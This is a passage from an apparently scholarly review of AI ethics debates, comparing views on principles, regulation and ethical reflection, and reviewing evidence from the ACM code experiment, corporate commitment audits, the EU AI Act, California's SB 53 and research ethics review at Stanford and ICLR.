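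Van Maanen follows the philosopher Raymond Geuss in holding that "What should I do?" is often a poor place to start, because it assumes that the individual can change much. If one person persuaded Amazon to make its smart speakers less harmful to the environment, a competitor could take Amazon's place. Van Maanen would begin by asking who does what to whom and for whose benefit, when to act, what makes the present arrangement seem legitimate, and with whom to act. Van Maanen would look for guidance in stories of earlier efforts, such as the 2018 walkout by Google employees, rather than in principles.

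Van Maanen would also call this work "politics" rather than "ethics" to make it harder for companies to use in their publicity, but the new name probably won't protect it for long. Reasoning from cases also has a weakness. Blaise Pascal accused the casuists of losing sight of their beliefs as they studied ever more detailed cases, and a company with good lawyers could find a reason why its own case is special.

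Mühlhoff's *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025) keeps the word "ethics" and divides the work into two steps. Ethicists should first critique the prevailing ideas about AI, including their own, by asking how those ideas arose and who benefits from them. Then they should make judgements and support the state in regulating the industry. Mühlhoff argues that academics who skip the critique and go straight to measuring bias provide a free service to companies, while those who never get beyond critique leave political action to others.

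Rességuier and Rodrigues share this concern with power, but they continued to write recommendations and help produce guidelines. Mühlhoff is suspicious of such documents, especially when industry commissions them. Van Maanen has a related complaint that Delacroix and Wagner present ethics and regulation as too harmonious, and argues that an ethicist should sometimes be free to say no without suggesting an improvement.

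However, a focus on corporate power can excuse everyone else too easily. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026), the interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, uses "us-washing" for criticism of AI that hides the critics' own faults. Harcourt once saw a note on a station cash register telling staff to smile when they gave change. People who had already turned a smile into a tool of customer satisfaction, Harcourt argues, should not be surprised that they went on to build chatbots that ask how a user is feeling. Harcourt blames consumers as well as producers, because consumers have long treated other people as means to satisfy their wishes.

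This is a fair point about motives, but "we" includes people with very unequal influence. A micro-worker who labels data for a chatbot is less responsible for it than the executive who decides to release it. Mühlhoff deals with this better by giving users, voters, politicians and ethicists different responsibilities, and by rejecting the excuse that people who profit from a harmful system played only a small part in it.

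### How other scholars have used the commentary

Several of these writers cite Rességuier and Rodrigues's 2020 commentary, mostly for its account of what is wrong with AI ethics. Munn uses it to argue that ethics is being used in place of regulation and cannot enforce compliance. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, also cites it on the lack of enforcement of principles, then proposes that developers cultivate justice, honesty, responsibility and care. Van Maanen borrows the phrase "law conception of ethics" to describe lists of principles. Corrêa and colleagues quote its complaint that AI ethics barely uses the "great powerful teeth" of ethics, then call for regulation.

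Later papers largely leave out Rességuier and Rodrigues's positive proposal. Corrêa and colleagues repeat that ethics has teeth but don't explain what the teeth are. Hagendorff uses "care" to mean a character trait that motivates developers to avoid harm. Despite the similar name, it differs from the ethics of care because it does not particularly involve attention to who holds power. Van Maanen's questions resemble ethics as attention, but they come from Geuss. Andes and colleagues kept more of the idea than the others, but within a method based on principles.

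The title may be partly responsible, since most readers will probably take "toothless" to mean a lack of sanctions.

### Police use of facial recognition

Suppose a city's police want to compare faces on street cameras with a watchlist of suspects. The case is realistic enough, since Corrêa and colleagues reported in 2022 that Brazil's federal police were using facial recognition. Most of these writers discuss the technology briefly or not at all, so most answers in the table below are inferences from their general positions.

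| Position | What they would ask | What they would demand or forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Munn | How do error rates differ by skin colour and gender? Whom have the police targeted in the past? | Audits, consultation with the people most affected, and fines or a ban for harmful systems |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Who built the system, and to whom do they answer? | Laws with sanctions, and regulated developers |
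| Delacroix and Wagner | Is this use risky enough to need a licence? | A licence, and professional standards that the public helps to write |
| Defenders of principles | What do privacy and fairness require here? | Specific rules, and a professional culture that supports them |
| Bietti | Could the system harm Black people even if it were accurate? | Possibly a ban on police use |
| Van Maanen | Who benefits, and who could act together against it? | Collective action that learns from earlier campaigns |
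| Mühlhoff | Do we want the police and the vendor to have this power? | Public debate and state regulation |
| Harcourt | Which of our own wishes created the demand for it? | No particular rule, but honesty about shared responsibility |
| Rességuier and Rodrigues | Which neighbourhoods will get the cameras, and how did the police compile the watchlist? | Law, where self-regulation would leave people exposed |

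The disagreement is sharpest when the system is accurate. A vendor could respond to *Gender Shades* by training on a more balanced set of faces until the error rates were equal. An auditor who checked only accuracy would then have little to object to. Bietti argues that correcting the bias is not enough, because the police could still use the corrected system in ways that irreparably harm Black people. Anyone who asks about power, as Rességuier and Rodrigues do, will reach the same concern. A principle of justice could also raise it if people read the principle broadly, but the vendor has an obvious interest in reading it to mean equal error rates.

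Attention can reveal what the cameras would do to a neighbourhood, but it cannot settle the choice between a licence and a ban. Licensing police use under set conditions means accepting that some use is legitimate. To decide how much intrusion public safety justifies, people need a view about how much privacy and security matter.

### Three cruxes

Much of the debate depends on three questions.

Munn, and Corrêa and colleagues, think principles do very little to change conduct, and cite an experiment in which a professional code made no detectable difference to developers' decisions. Someone who values principles for their influence on culture can answer that such changes take years. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) describes several ways an ethical concern can disappear during AI development. People may fail to perceive it, decide that something else outweighs it, meet an obstacle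 that blocks it, or build in a safeguard that doesn't last. Attention would help people perceive a concern, but would help much less if a manager refused to act on it.

Munn thinks that ethics principles delay law by giving companies time to carry on as before. Others think that principles prepare for law by providing the concepts and professional support that later legislation needs. The same document could do both, weakening the case for one bill and influencing the wording of the next.

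Rességuier and Rodrigues's argument depends, at least in part, on attention resisting misuse better than principles do, although outsiders can hold a company to a published list of principles. If Bietti is right about corporate ethics, the choice between attention and principles matters less than who controls the work, since a company that can silence or dismiss its ethicists can misuse either one.

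## What the evidence says about principles, law and ethical reflection

The evidence on principles comes from an experiment with software developers and several studies of what companies say they have done. Public documents show fairly well how principles turned into law. There is much less evidence on whether ethical reflection resists misuse.

### Whether principles change conduct

The experiment that Munn and Corrêa et al. cite is reported in McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill's *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the code of ethics of the ACM, the professional association, and showed them a short version. They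 told the rest only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, including one about whether to copy company data onto a personal drive to continue working at home, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

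The study may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and it measured only what people said they would do. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, though others found no effect.

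The experiment by McNamara and colleagues is an even weaker test of the claim that principles gradually shape a profession's culture and what its members notice. Participants saw an imaginary company's code once, and the scenarios spelled out the dilemma, so nobody had to notice it. The experiment is good evidence that just giving developers a code doesn't improve their decisions, but it provides little evidence about what ten years of training and example would do.

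More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked about news stories was willing to write the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing. Remembering a real case may therefore influence people's decisions more than reading a general rule, as van Maanen's casuists would expect. But students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, and only one professional mentioned the scandal.

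Studies of companies come closer to real conduct, although they depend heavily on what companies publish. In *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, De Laat (2021) searched the web for what 24 companies had done about their AI principles. All of them built their own AI. Nineteen had published their own principles, and the other five had only joined the Partnership on AI. De Laat concluded that about three of the largest companies, roughly an eighth of the sample, had taken valuable steps, mainly by developing and publicly releasing software tools, and that the charge of mere ethics-washing did not apply to them. A tool that detects bias is useful, but its release doesn't show that the company ever held back a product because of what the tool found.

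Voluntary commitments are more specific than most principles, which makes them easier to check. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, including to test models for dangerous abilities and report their limitations. Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

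A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company that guards its models well but doesn't disclose how gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some companies that scored zero on security hardly develop models. The study also doesn't show which companies would have done the same things without promising anything. Still, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised, and the White House had set up no way to check the rest.

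In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and found "ethics" or a related word in only 16 of them. In 2024 "ethics" appeared seven times, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times. The article that used the word most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included it. The word was more common in OpenAI's research publications, where it appeared in 31 of 180.

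Wilfley and colleagues say their results identify significant ethics-washing, but counting words cannot establish that. A company can work on fairness or privacy under the heading of safety, and the study leaves the comparison with actual practice to later research. One could even argue that the results point away from ethics-washing, because a company that hardly mentions ethics isn't using the word much to improve its image. The results are more useful for showing that anyone who looks only for statements about "ethics" will miss most of the promises that a leading AI company now makes.

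Google's pledge on weapons was fairly clear, although critics often complain that principles are vague. In its 2018 principles, the company listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. It dropped this list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

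The pledge may well have restrained Google while it lasted. In October 2018, the company withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. Because the pledge was clearly worded, everyone could also see what had changed in 2025. But however well the pledge was drafted, nobody outside the company could enforce it, and Google was free to drop it when it became inconvenient.

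### Whether principles delay or prepare law

The EU offers the best example of principles preceding a law on the same subject. The expert group's 2019 guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and Moraes (2026) points out in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection* that recital 27 of the AI Act names all seven. A recital explains a law's purpose and imposes no duties of its own, but most of the seven also have counterparts among the Act's binding duties for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education, policing and border control.

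| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Closest duty for high-risk systems in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A design that lets people oversee the system and override it (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Rules for managing training data (Article 10), alongside separate data protection law |
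| Transparency | Instructions and information for organisations that use the system (Article 13) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data (Article 10) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No direct counterpart, though the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95) |
| Accountability | Risk management, technical documentation and logs (Articles 9, 11 and 12) |

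*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* says that a company can be fined up to €15 million for breaking these duties, or a percentage of its turnover if that is higher. The Act also sets red lines, which were removed from the guidelines before publication. For instance, it bans social scoring and some kinds of manipulation and emotion recognition.

This supports the view that principles can prepare for law, although the Act's resemblance to the principles doesn't prove that they influenced it. Lawmakers could have taken several of these ideas from data protection law, and much of the Act's structure comes from EU rules on product safety. Two of Rességuier and Rodrigues's main examples, energy consumption and the treatment of micro-workers, belong under societal and environmental well-being, which the table shows is the requirement least reflected in law.

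Moraes argues that ethical guidance cannot do what law does, because a court can settle what a legal rule requires and punish a breach, whereas developers who follow ethical guidance decide for themselves what it means in practice. Moraes directs this criticism at "ethics by design", the practice of building ethical requirements into a system from the start, but would keep the practice as a complement to law. Rességuier and Rodrigues's own project, SIENNA, helped to develop ethics by design.

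The charge that principles delay law is harder to test. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two years after the guidelines, and nobody knows whether it would have acted sooner without them. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus later delayed the high-risk duties for other reasons, moving them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force. By December 2027, more than eight and a half years will have passed since the guidelines, so binding law can also leave people waiting a long time for protection.

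California has turned some of AI companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI developers promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks from their models. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires such frameworks from companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistle-blowers, as Rességuier and Rodrigues recommended in 2021.

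Other states have followed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, the news site The Paypers reported in November 2026. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could matter a lot, because without them a regulator depends largely on what the company discloses.

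California's law makes companies' promises about catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, enforceable. This partly answers the complaint that companies can break their promises with impunity. However, each company still writes its own framework, and a cautious lawyer may now advise it to promise less. The company can also change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Its principles on fairness or privacy remain voluntary. Google's weapons pledge would probably have fallen outside the law too, and the AI Act wouldn't have helped because it exempts systems made exclusively for military purposes.

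### Whether reflection resists misuse

No study appears to have directly tested ethics as attention. A good test might be to train some development teams to look at context and power, give others a list of principles, and compare which harms the teams noticed and what they changed in their products. Researchers have instead studied who controls ethical reflection inside an organisation and what happens when a funder or a conference requires it.

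Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, consider how an outsider can recognise a "symbolic" ethics office, one that advertises ethical values without changing what the organisation does. They argue that a serious office has power, meaning that it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, other people could not easily do its work, and closing it would quickly disrupt the rest of the organisation. Google's outside council of 2019 fails this test, because its unpaid members were to meet only four times a year and Google dissolved it after nine days with no obvious disruption to its business.

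Biddle and colleagues suggest questions that a journalist or auditor could ask, including these:

- Can the office refuse to approve a project, and has it ever done so?
- Do other departments consistently follow its requirements?
- What would go wrong for the organisation if the office did not exist?
- Does it have enough money and staff to oversee the organisation's AI work?
- Can current and former employees criticise the organisation freely?

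Rességuier and Rodrigues argue that a company that advertises its ethics owes people answers to questions about them. A refusal to answer is a reason to suspect ethics-washing, but it isn't proof.

This is a conceptual framework, and the article doesn't apply it systematically to real companies. It also acknowledges that power isn't enough. A powerful office may have too few staff, make exceptions when a deadline is close, or even help cover up misconduct.

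Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, in *When There's no Fun in Funding*, describe how projects can enlist academics as ethicists and then ignore them. In one example, taken from a real case, a law scholar refuses to be the ethics adviser to a surveillance project because she thinks it conflicts with human rights. The project names her as its adviser anyway and wins its grant. In another, a doctoral student joins a team that includes a technology company. His job is to reflect on responsible uses of AI in government, but his colleagues dispute his arguments or ignore them. The examples cannot show how common this treatment is, but they support the worry that a project can misuse open-ended reflection too.

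Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review gives reflection more influence, and resembles Rességuier's proposal for research ethics. Researchers who want a grant from the university's AI institute must describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines comments, and the institute releases the money only when the process is complete. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a team that planned to build AI tutors for schools. The panel raised the kinds of questions that ethics as attention should produce. It asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether a system designed to keep students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to design for classrooms with a teacher present and to work with experts on educational equity.

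In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked 16 teams to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41 proposals. The organisers surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 smaller grants, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

That is encouraging for a fairly light process, but it is based on researchers' own impressions. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and a few had applied partly because of the review. The results also can't separate the effect of attention from that of principles, since the form asked applicants to state general principles and explain how their design followed them.

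The review also offers some evidence that tying reflection to money can make people less candid. In early statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued it was unlikely. The organisers changed the form so that applicants had to explain what they would do about the risk. When one team acknowledged that others might misuse its satellite-imaging models, the panel replied that naming the possibility "does not carry teeth".

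Stanford's ethics and society review has at least lasted, and Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) draws on five years of requiring it for the institute's grants. But David Magnus, one of the review's founders, said in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that the biggest challenge was making it work for many more than 35 or 40 proposals.

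Results from a much larger setting are less encouraging. Reviewers for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and later appeared publicly elsewhere. In 217 cases the authors had made no visible change in response to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed how they wrote about it. Only 76 papers, or 17%, showed relevant changes to research methods or procedures, such as removing personal identifiers or adding safety evaluations.

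Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. This is close to ethics-washing on a small scale, but only three authors agreed to an interview, so the researchers could not establish motives in most cases. The study also doesn't cover papers the conference accepted or authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. Some flags were probably mistaken, in which case the authors had no reason to change their research.

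The 17% at ICLR and the 58% at Stanford are not comparable, because one comes from reading papers and the other from asking researchers. Timing could still explain part of the difference. Stanford's panel comments before the work begins, when the design is easy to change, while a conference reviewer usually sees a finished study. Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend earlier review, and want authors to disclose previous ethics flags when they resubmit a paper.

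At a University of Oxford workshop in March 2024, researchers and ethics committee members considered the existing committees a good basis for reviewing AI research (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025, *Ethics Review of AI research*). They suggested repeating the review periodically, however, because the best AI method for a study may change after approval. Some worried that committees would be too strict with a project merely because it involved AI. These were participants' opinions, and nobody has yet shown that periodic review leads to better research.

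More review may not lead to deeper reflection, either. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that review boards most commonly prompted security researchers to consider ethics, but the researchers rarely said the boards made anyone think about it deeply. Most boards lacked the expertise to advise on the more technical studies, and usually didn't examine them in detail.
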